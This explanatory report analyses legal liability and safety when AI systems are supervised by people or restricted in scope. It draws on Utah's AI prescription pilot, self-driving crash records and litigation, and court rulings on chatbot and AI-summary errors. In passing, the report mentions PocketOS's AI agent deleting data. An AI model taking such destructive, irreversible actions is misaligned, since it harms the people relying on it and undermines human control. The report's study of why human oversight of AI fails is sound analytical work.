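The later sampling adds evidence slowly. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them each month is dangerous. If physicians review a random 10%, it would take ten months on average for a dangerous one to appear in the sample. At 5% it would take 20 months. The physician would also have to notice the danger. Reports from patients and pharmacists, which the agreement requires Doctronic to pass on, may well reveal a problem sooner.

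### Why agreement does not rule out harm

Physicians judged Doctronic's renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient's kidneys have begun to fail since the last prescription, but the patient doesn't know and the pharmacy database holds no test results. The AI recommends renewal, the physician sees the same reassuring answers and agrees, and the drug builds up in the patient's blood. If this happened to ten patients in 1,000, physicians could agree with the AI in all 1,000 cases even though ten patients were harmed.

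A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment often were. A high agreement rate could therefore mean that the AI is good or that the reviewers have stopped looking closely. Planted errors would help distinguish between these explanations.

Disagreement is an equally poor measure of harm. A physician may ask for a blood test before renewing a drug that would have done no harm. The disagreement rate also counts a needless query about a vitamin the same as a dangerous renewal of a blood thinner. Doctronic's risk ratings of its disagreements help with the second problem, but they cover only the cases where someone objected.

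To measure harm, the state would have to follow patients for months after their renewals, count bleeds, hospital admissions and lapses in treatment, and compare these patients with similar ones who renewed through a doctor. The comparison matters because ordinary renewals also go wrong and missed medication is dangerous too. One estimate in the AI office's memo links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

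Utah has left most of these measurements for later phases, once it has more evidence of safety. After three months, it had no robust evidence of benefit. The delay has a practical reason, since nobody can observe what happens without a physician's approval while every renewal requires it. But the state will therefore have to rely mainly on the agreement rate when it decides whether to lift prior approval.

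### The legal bargain

Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for letting an AI authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the plan. The division also waives certain actions for unlawful or unprofessional conduct against the doctor named on the prescription, but only if the doctor's role is limited to being the named prescriber and the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. A doctor who carelessly approved a renewal during the first phase had a larger role than that, so the protection may not apply.

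The division's agreement with Doctronic does not waive or modify any remedy of a person harmed by the AI. Legion's agreement has the same limit. Suppose Doctronic's AI renews a blood thinner that a patient should have stopped, and the patient has a serious bleed. The division would not discipline Doctronic for practising medicine without a licence, but the patient could still sue the company. Doctronic's agreement removes only the risk of certain regulatory penalties, so it does not change s, the company's share of the loss in the exposure formula.

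Even when a patient's right to a legal remedy is preserved, the patient may not be able to obtain one. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, law professor Michelle Mello, who sits on the state's health AI advisory group, says the courts have not worked out liability in such cases, mostly because nobody has brought one to court. A patient might find it hard to prove that a doctor who never saw the case was negligent, and would then depend on a claim against Doctronic, which has taken out a malpractice policy for its AI.

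Doctronic's own terms of service could also have limited what an injured patient recovered. The AI office found that they said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had enforced the cap, a patient with $50,000 in hospital bills might have recovered $200. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and, for AI renewals, removing the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship. The state's later slides list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot.

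The state has protected itself more thoroughly, by requiring Doctronic to hold the AI office and the licensing division harmless from claims arising from the pilot. Those two bodies decide when physicians stop reviewing, and they would pay little if they decided too early.

Utah also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves open whether its AI is a medical device that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which the states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

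## What has automated driving shown about supervised and restricted systems?

Utah's pilots are too small to show how often AI prescribing injures people. Automated driving offers better evidence, because the cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles and American companies must report their crashes. Companies have also tried two nearly opposite arrangements. Some sell cars that drive themselves almost anywhere while the owner supervises, and others run cars with nobody at the wheel, but only within a fixed operating domain.

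SAE International, an engineering association, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Three of the levels matter here.

| Level | Where the system works | What the person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | many kinds of road | watch all the time and be ready to take over | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3 | limited conditions | take over when the car asks | Mercedes' Drive Pilot |
| 4 | a fixed operating domain | nothing | Waymo's robotaxis |

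Level 2 therefore relies on monitoring, and Level 4 relies on restriction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that no car has reached Level 5, which means driving in all conditions without a person.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a driverless car, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake.

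The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the vehicle's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. That left Vasquez as the main safeguard. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

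The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether drivers were watching the road.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged only the supervisor, Vasquez. She was accused of negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family on confidential terms within two weeks of the crash.

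### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla sells a supervised system to the public. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

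Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways without cross traffic but let drivers use it on other roads, although it could have blocked Autopilot there based on the car's location. They also argued that the car did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told jurors that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla blamed McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

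In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, the supervising driver, responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards against Tesla of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The first two sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million in total compensation. With punitive damages, Tesla's bill of $243 million was nearly twice that total, even though the jury assigned most of the responsibility to the driver.

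Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, Electrek (2026) reports. After the verdict, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to set it aside. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief opposing what they called a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", which presumably include blocking Autopilot by location. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That cut would reduce the total to about $170 million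 if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

Tesla has settled other cases. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports a settlement over a fatal 2023 crash involving Tesla's more advanced supervised system. In September 2026 the company settled a suit over a Model S on Autopilot that had hit a fire engine on a California highway at about 70 mph, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the judge had allowed claims of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed and that the settlement's terms are confidential. Such settlements may compensate victims, but they leave open what a jury would have decided about the design.

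In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in which it had identified 467 relevant crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Without matching mileage, the count can't show whether drivers using Autopilot crash more than other drivers, but it does show that human supervision failed repeatedly in the situations it was there for. IIHS blames monotony and excessive trust, which is consistent with the vigilance research on reviewers.

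### Waymo's record

Waymo, Google's sister company, runs Level 4 robotaxis in parts of several American cities. It publishes figures for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. Based on these figures, its cars had about 183 crashes in which anyone was hurt, while average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,024. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the numbers are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

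The human baseline comes from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The company does these calculations itself, but it releases the underlying data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

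IIHS researchers independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They used crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and included only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, they counted 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, against 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion human-driven miles. Waymo's rate was about 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of about 4.1.

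Insurance claims come closer to measuring liability, because they count how often someone sought money. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over about 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, adjusted for location, and found fewer claims for the driverless cars. Waymo (2024) also reports reductions almost as large when the comparison is with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment.

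| Comparison | Who made it | Driverless miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | Waymo | 271.3 million | 95% |
| Crashes a person would report to the police | Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | 68% |
| Property damage claims, all drivers | Swiss Re and Waymo | about 25 million | 88% |
| Bodily injury claims, all drivers | Swiss Re and Waymo | about 25 million | 92% |
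| Property damage claims, recent cars | Swiss Re and Waymo | about 25 million | 86% |
| Bodily injury claims, recent cars | Swiss Re and Waymo | about 25 million | 90% |

Claims may have fallen further than crashes partly because other drivers cause many of the crashes that remain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Waymo's figures, rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. A robotaxi firm usually owes little when someone else hits its stationary car, so its liability can fall faster than the number of people hurt.

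### Limits of the comparison

Some of the reduction in injuries occurs because some driverless cars carry no passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Among the crashes Jang compared for severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the 38-point gap between driverless and human-driven crashes.

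They cannot account for all of Waymo's advantage. Jang compared the outcomes of crashes, not how often crashes occur. Waymo also points out that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened were 82% rarer, and an airbag opens whether or not the robotaxi has a passenger.

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS relied on descriptions that the companies wrote. When Jang used a language model to sort similar reports, it classed 46% of the crashes in which a police agency was involved as not worth reporting, because the descriptions didn't mention the police. If Teoh and colleagues missed crashes for the same reason, the true reduction is smaller than 68%.

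The IIHS results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would change the result substantially. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

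None of the studies isolates the effect of restriction. Because the human baseline covers similar streets, the reductions measure how well Waymo drives inside its domain, not how many crashes it avoided by staying off freeways and out of snow. To measure that, Waymo would have to send the same cars into places it considers unsuitable. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a company that chooses its domain carefully can remove the driver and still have far fewer crashes than people do there.

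Restricting a weak driving system to a small area does not make it safe. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* reports that Tesla's robotaxis, which operate in a limited area of Austin, had 15 crashes in about 800,000 miles up to mid-March 2026, or one per 53,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles. The comparison is harsh on Tesla because robotaxi firms must report very slight contacts. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Even so, Tesla's figures show no advantage over human drivers like Waymo's.

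Waymo's cars can still contact a remote worker for information about a confusing scene, which is a form of escalation. Waymo and Tesla also differ in their sensors, maps and software, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to the restriction alone. A fair test of supervision against restriction would use the same car in both arrangements.

### Who pays when nobody is driving

If a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, there is no human driver to hold liable. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the vehicle's maker, the driving system's developer and the remote operator among those who could be liable for a Level 4 crash. No federal statute in the United States settles who is liable, so victims rely on state law and ordinary claims for negligence or defective products. Waymo develops the driving system and operates the fleet, so it has few others to blame.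 When separate firms do these jobs, the victim may have to sue several of them.

In Tempe, the authorities had a supervisor to prosecute. An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how much the outcome changes without one. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw her in front of a robotaxi from Cruise, then part of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise settled with her for a reported $8 million to $12 million, and California suspended its permits.

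Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, these notices can affect the company's permit, so the company may lose access to its operating domain even if nobody was hurt.

### The handover problem

Level 3 automation combines restriction with a person on standby. The car drives itself in limited conditions and the person can look away, but the car can signal them to take over. Someone who has been reading email then needs time to look up, understand the traffic and steer. If that takes ten seconds, a car going 60 mph will travel 880 feet in the meantime.

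After a crash in a Level 3 car, the manufacturer looks responsible if the car's request to take over came too late, and the driver does if they ignored a timely request. Many crashes could fall between these cases, and Greenberg Traurig warns that both the manufacturer and the driver may then face claims. It says some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 because of this risk.

In 2015 Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever its cars drove autonomously. Mercedes later accepted responsibility for Drive Pilot's driving while the system was on, but only if drivers met their own duties, such as responding to a request to take over. It also restricted the system heavily. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain freeways at up to 40 mph. It gave drivers ten seconds to take over and stopped the car if they didn't. The speed cap made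 a crash less severe and the handover easier, since a car at 40 mph covers only about 590 feet in ten seconds.

Audi developed a Level 3 system for its 2017 A8 but never activated it for customers. In early 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the revised S-Class and turned to a Level 2 system that works on many more roads. Press reports attributed the decision to weak demand and high costs, so liability may not have been the reason. The change still moved responsibility back to drivers, who must watch the road while using the Level 2 system.

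Tesla takes the opposite position from Volvo and tells owners that they remain responsible while Autopilot or its more advanced system is on. *Benavides* shows that a jury may not accept this as a complete defense.

### The UK's division of responsibility

Britain has tried to settle these questions by statute before self-driving cars arrive. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and is called the authorised self-driving entity. The driver of a car that needs constant monitoring stays responsible in the usual way.

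Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, explain the two modes the Act allows. In one, a "user-in-charge" sits in the car and may have to take over. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the company is responsible and the user commits no driving offence. The user still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured and passengers wear seat belts. In the other mode, nobody aboard has to be ready to drive, and a company is responsible for the journey.

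The Act also requires the car to give the user enough warning to take over driving. The user keeps the immunity during the warning period but becomes responsible as an ordinary driver once it ends, even if they have not touched the wheel. This rule fixes in advance when responsibility passes, though the parties could still argue about whether the warning was adequate.

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with compensation separately. If an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the software developer. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective.

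Most of this is still untested. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027, and that companies could run small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, the division between company and user was not fully in force in late 2026. When Soder and colleagues wrote, Britain had no such cars on its roads, and they acknowledge there was little evidence of how well the rules would work.

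### Applying the division to other AI agents

Soder and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for AI agents and argue that liability should depend on who controls the agent. At levels 1 to 3 the user is usually in charge and would bear most of the liability. At levels 4 and 5 the agent decides more for itself, so the developer would bear more of it. For example, a bookkeeper who chooses each payment would be liable for a wrong one, but if an agent paid invoices overnight, the developer would be liable for more of its mistakes. They expect this to encourage developers to build better controls, such as approval steps for large payments.

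The proposal's weakness is that an approval step can give a person formal control but little real control, as when Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through. If liability passed to whoever clicked "approve", developers could add approval prompts to protect themselves, and users would end up in Vasquez's position. The British rules guard against this by not counting a car as self-driving if its safety depends on a person watching it. An equivalent rule for agents would depend on whether a typical user could realistically have caught the mistake in the time available.

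Moving liability away from users creates the opposite danger, because people might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if they expected the developer to pay. Soder and colleagues warn of this and therefore want users to remain responsible for choosing a suitable agent and overseeing it. User responsibility matters more for agents than for cars, because a robotaxi passenger chooses only a destination, but a company that deploys an agent also chooses its tools, credentials and permissions.

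Cars differ from AI agents in other ways too. British law requires a car to be authorised before it can drive itself, and Soder and colleagues note that agents are not subject to a comparable regime. Waymo can map its streets and refuse trips outside them, but an office agent may meet an unfamiliar website or file at any step, and its deployer may not know which of them are dangerous. A car in difficulty can also usually slow down and stop, though the Cruise accident shows that this can go wrong. Stopping PocketOS's agent after the deletion would not have restored the data.

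Driving also has a unit of exposure, the mile, so researchers can divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with police records of human driving. AI agents have no equivalent unit, since reading a log and deleting a database each count as one action. Few organisations record how often their employees make the mistakes that agents make. The driving data are also incomplete, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because other firms do not publish their mileage.

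Drivers in Britain must carry insurance, and under the 2018 Act the insurer pays victims before anyone has settled who was at fault. If an AI agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, the customer has no such insurer to turn to. The customer would have to find out which company was responsible and sue it, and negligence law often does not cover purely financial loss.

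## How do courts and jurors treat a system that was restricted or supervised?

Someone who sues over an AI system's mistake usually has to persuade a judge or jury that a person or company was at fault. Few such cases have reached a verdict, and most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers have presented invented cases to members of the public. The three experiments below all concern doctors who supervise an AI. None tested how jurors respond to restrictions, though the jury in *Benavides* held Tesla partly responsible after hearing that the company could have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

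### Overruling an AI that was right

Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in the journal *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 adults read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether each was liable. There were five versions of the story. One left out AI. In the others, an AI had also read the scan and had either found the problem or missed it, and some participants learned how often the AI made mistakes. For the brain bleed, the results included these:

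| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row is the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that knowing the error rates also made people more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly overruled the AI. He suspects that people otherwise overestimate AI's accuracy.

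Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, while in the other, the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI.

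Among people told of a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told of two readings. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. Two readings lowered the share of people blaming the radiologist to about its level in the first experiment with no AI.

The extra reading did not help the patient, since both radiologists overruled a correct warning and both patients suffered the same injury. In the exposure formula, the second reading lowered s, the radiologist's share of the loss, but not the harm. Real radiologists might catch more bleeds if they formed a view before seeing the AI's, but this experiment could not measure that. It also cannot separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of reading first without the AI. Bernstein accepts that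 two readings take longer and thinks each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower liability.

### Following or rejecting treatment advice

AI systems also recommend treatments, some of them unusual. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether following such advice lowers a physician's risk of liability. Their participants were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the decision to lay jurors.

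All participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Each participant saw one of the four combinations and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision as the physician.

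| The physician's decision | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | about 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among Americans, the AI's support raised ratings by 0.42 of a point for either dose. Among German physicians, it clearly raised ratings only for the unusual dose, by about three-quarters of a point. Among German adults, it raised ratings only for the standard dose.

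When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated a physician who accepted the advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, which conflicted with ordinary practice, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice as about equally reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not deter doctors from using AI. The evidence that the physician group rated the two choices equally is fairly weak, because the sample was small and the results don't rule out an advantage of up to about 0.7 of a point for accepting the unusual advice.

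### From opinions to verdicts

These experiments measure how blameworthy a doctor seems to someone reading a short summary alone. A real juror hears opposing experts, receives instructions from a judge and argues with other jurors. The patient must also prove that the mistake caused the injury, which Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants to assume. Every average in the table is above 4, the middle of the scale, so it is unclear whether any of these physicians would have lost. The analysis also excludes nearly half of the American participants because they did not finish or failed attention checks.

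A difference between individuals can grow or shrink when they form a jury. If 12 jurors were drawn at random from people like those in the brain-scan experiment, and the verdict followed the initial majority, at least seven would side with the patient about 94% of the time with one reading and about 47% of the time with two. The 22-point gap between individuals would become a 47-point gap between juries. If the judge required unanimity and the jurors were stubborn, many of these cases would end without a verdict.

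The experiments also cover only cases in which the patient was injured and sued, so they leave out the lawsuits that better supervision prevents. A radiologist who overrules a false alarm spares the patient a needless test, but no jury can give the radiologist credit for it because nobody sues.

This gives reviewers a reason to defer to the AI. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses its warning may face a jury where three-quarters of the members start out hostile. One who accepts a false alarm orders another scan, and the patient probably complains about the wait at most. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the brain-scan study, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that patients bear the anxiety and everyone pays for the extra tests. Reviewers catch an AI's mistakes only if they are willing to disagree with it, so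 the prospect of liability could make some of them worse at the job. Telling jurors the AI's error rate would reduce the pressure to defer, but a radiologist cannot be sure that a judge will allow it.

### Warnings and checks by the user

Companies sometimes argue that the customer should have checked what the AI wrote. Air Canada made this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before a tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. The airline refused the discount and argued that he could have read the page. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the airline also called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

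The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found the airline negligent and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was more accurate than another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning would count against any deployer that relies on a link to the correct information as its safeguard.

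A regional court in Munich went further in May 2026. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), concerned the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google suggested, the summary described the publisher as known for dubious practices. The AI had mixed it up with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

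Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check but held that this did not excuse a false statement. It compared users to people who read only the headlines of a newspaper. The summary made sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The court added that the summary would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

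The court also said Google could have compared the summary with the pages behind it. Google would have to automate this check. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year, and assuming every search produces a summary. The court was willing to consider a duty to check only after someone complained. But the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still hadn't made the comparison.

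The ruling does not decide what effect a prominent warning would have. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that the summaries now end with a warning in small grey text that they may include mistakes, and doubts that this is enough. The court also issued only an interim order to stop making the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Such an order does not require proof of fault, but German law generally requires it for damages, so the publisher would have to show more to be compensated for lost sales.

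Google has appealed the Munich judgment, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. Four days after that judgment, a Berlin court refused to treat similar summaries as Google's own commercial communication. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) says the two courts took different views of what a search engine does, and that Berlin's is closer to how AI search works. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes the decisions as compatible. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and the summaries there, which listed cheaper imitations of branded perfumes, largely repeated the linked pages. In Munich, the AI generated a connection that none of its sources supported.

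That reading suggests that limiting the AI to claims its sources contain could reduce liability as well as harm. Germany's highest civil court may soon give clearer guidance. Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to that court in a related unfair competition case, and that courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg have also been willing to hold companies responsible for what their AI produces.

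### Doctors who sign off in seconds

American health insurers face a similar dispute about checks by their own staff. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using a system called PxDx, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and is not AI.

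Patients sued in California, arguing that their plans promised them a decision by a medical director, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, families in Minnesota and elsewhere allege that the insurer used an algorithm, nH Predict, in place of a doctor's judgement to cut off nursing care for elderly patients. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides its staff and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 the judge allowed the claims that UnitedHealth breached its contracts and performed them in bad faith, because the insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Federal Medicare law blocked the other claims.

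Both rulings came early in the cases and decided only that some claims could proceed, so they do not establish how many seconds a review must take. They do show how plaintiffs can sue over purely financial loss despite the gap in negligence law. The families do not have to show that the algorithm was badly designed if they can prove that the insurer promised them a doctor's decision and gave them something else. An insurer that had promised only an automated decision would be harder to sue on this ground, though it might violate the statutes that require human review.

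### Supervisors who take the blame

A doctor with a second or two per claim has very little control over the result but still signs it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. A human operator can take the blame for a failure and protect the company that designed the system, as Uber's safety driver arguably did in Tempe.

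Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of social workers who use software that predicts which children are at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child dies, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Htin concludes that having a person present should not by itself count as reasonable care, and that a deployer should have to design the job so that the person can do it. A court, for instance, might ask judges to write down their own reasoning before they see a defendant's risk score, much as a radiologist might read a scan before seeing the AI's result.

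The usual argument for holding professionals responsible for decisions they sign is that clients and patients rely on the signature. *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is a strong example. Two New York lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them after their opponents and the judge could not find them. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had the training and time to look up the cases, and nobody had stopped them from doing so. If lawyers could blame the software, they would have no reason to do the checking that clients pay them for.

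This reply is much weaker when the reviewer has no time, no access to the evidence or no power to refuse. But Htin goes too far in arguing that people are automatically in breach if a rule requires them to do what they cannot do reliably. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person could have done in the circumstances, so an impossible task should count in the reviewer's favour. Even in Htin's example of a tumour that only an AI can see, a doctor who cannot verify the image can still order a biopsy.

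Having a human reviewer can also protect the system's developer. Under the American "learned intermediary" rule, a drug company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor generally does not have to warn the patient. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that the developer of an AI for professionals should get similar protection if the system shows its sources, its uncertainty and the limits of its competence. If the system presents invented cases as though it had retrieved them from a database, Yao would put more of the liability on the developer. On this view, the doctor or lawyer is liable for ignoring the information, and the developer is liable for withholding it. This leaves out the employer, who may provide good information but too little time to read it.

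### How supervising can add to liability

A company that checks its AI system can take on new legal duties and create evidence against itself. The clearest authority is American, and much of it is in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law.

A company can take on a duty of care voluntarily. Under section 324A of the Restatement, someone who undertakes a service that protects others must perform it with reasonable care if, for example, people rely on it. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court applied the same idea to a lighthouse. The Coast Guard did not have to run one, but once sailors depended on the light, it had to take care to keep it working. Suppose a software vendor offers to watch a hospital's prescribing agent overnight, and the hospital stops watching it. If the vendor's staff then ignore an obvious overdose, the vendor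 may be liable to a patient to whom it previously owed no duty. Section 324A covers only physical harm, so it would not help someone whose savings an AI agent had lost.

Keeping control over work can also create liability. Under section 414, a company that hires an independent contractor is liable if it keeps control over part of the work and uses that control carelessly. In *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002), California's Supreme Court narrowed this rule for contractors' injured employees, holding that the hirer must have contributed to the injury and not merely had the power to prevent it. An AI agent is not legally a contractor, so a court would have to extend section 414 by analogy. Copyright law is stricter. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that vicarious liability for infringement depends on the "right and ability to supervise", which a user may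 lack if the agent acts too independently. A deployer that can see and stop every step would find it harder to argue that it lacked that right and ability.

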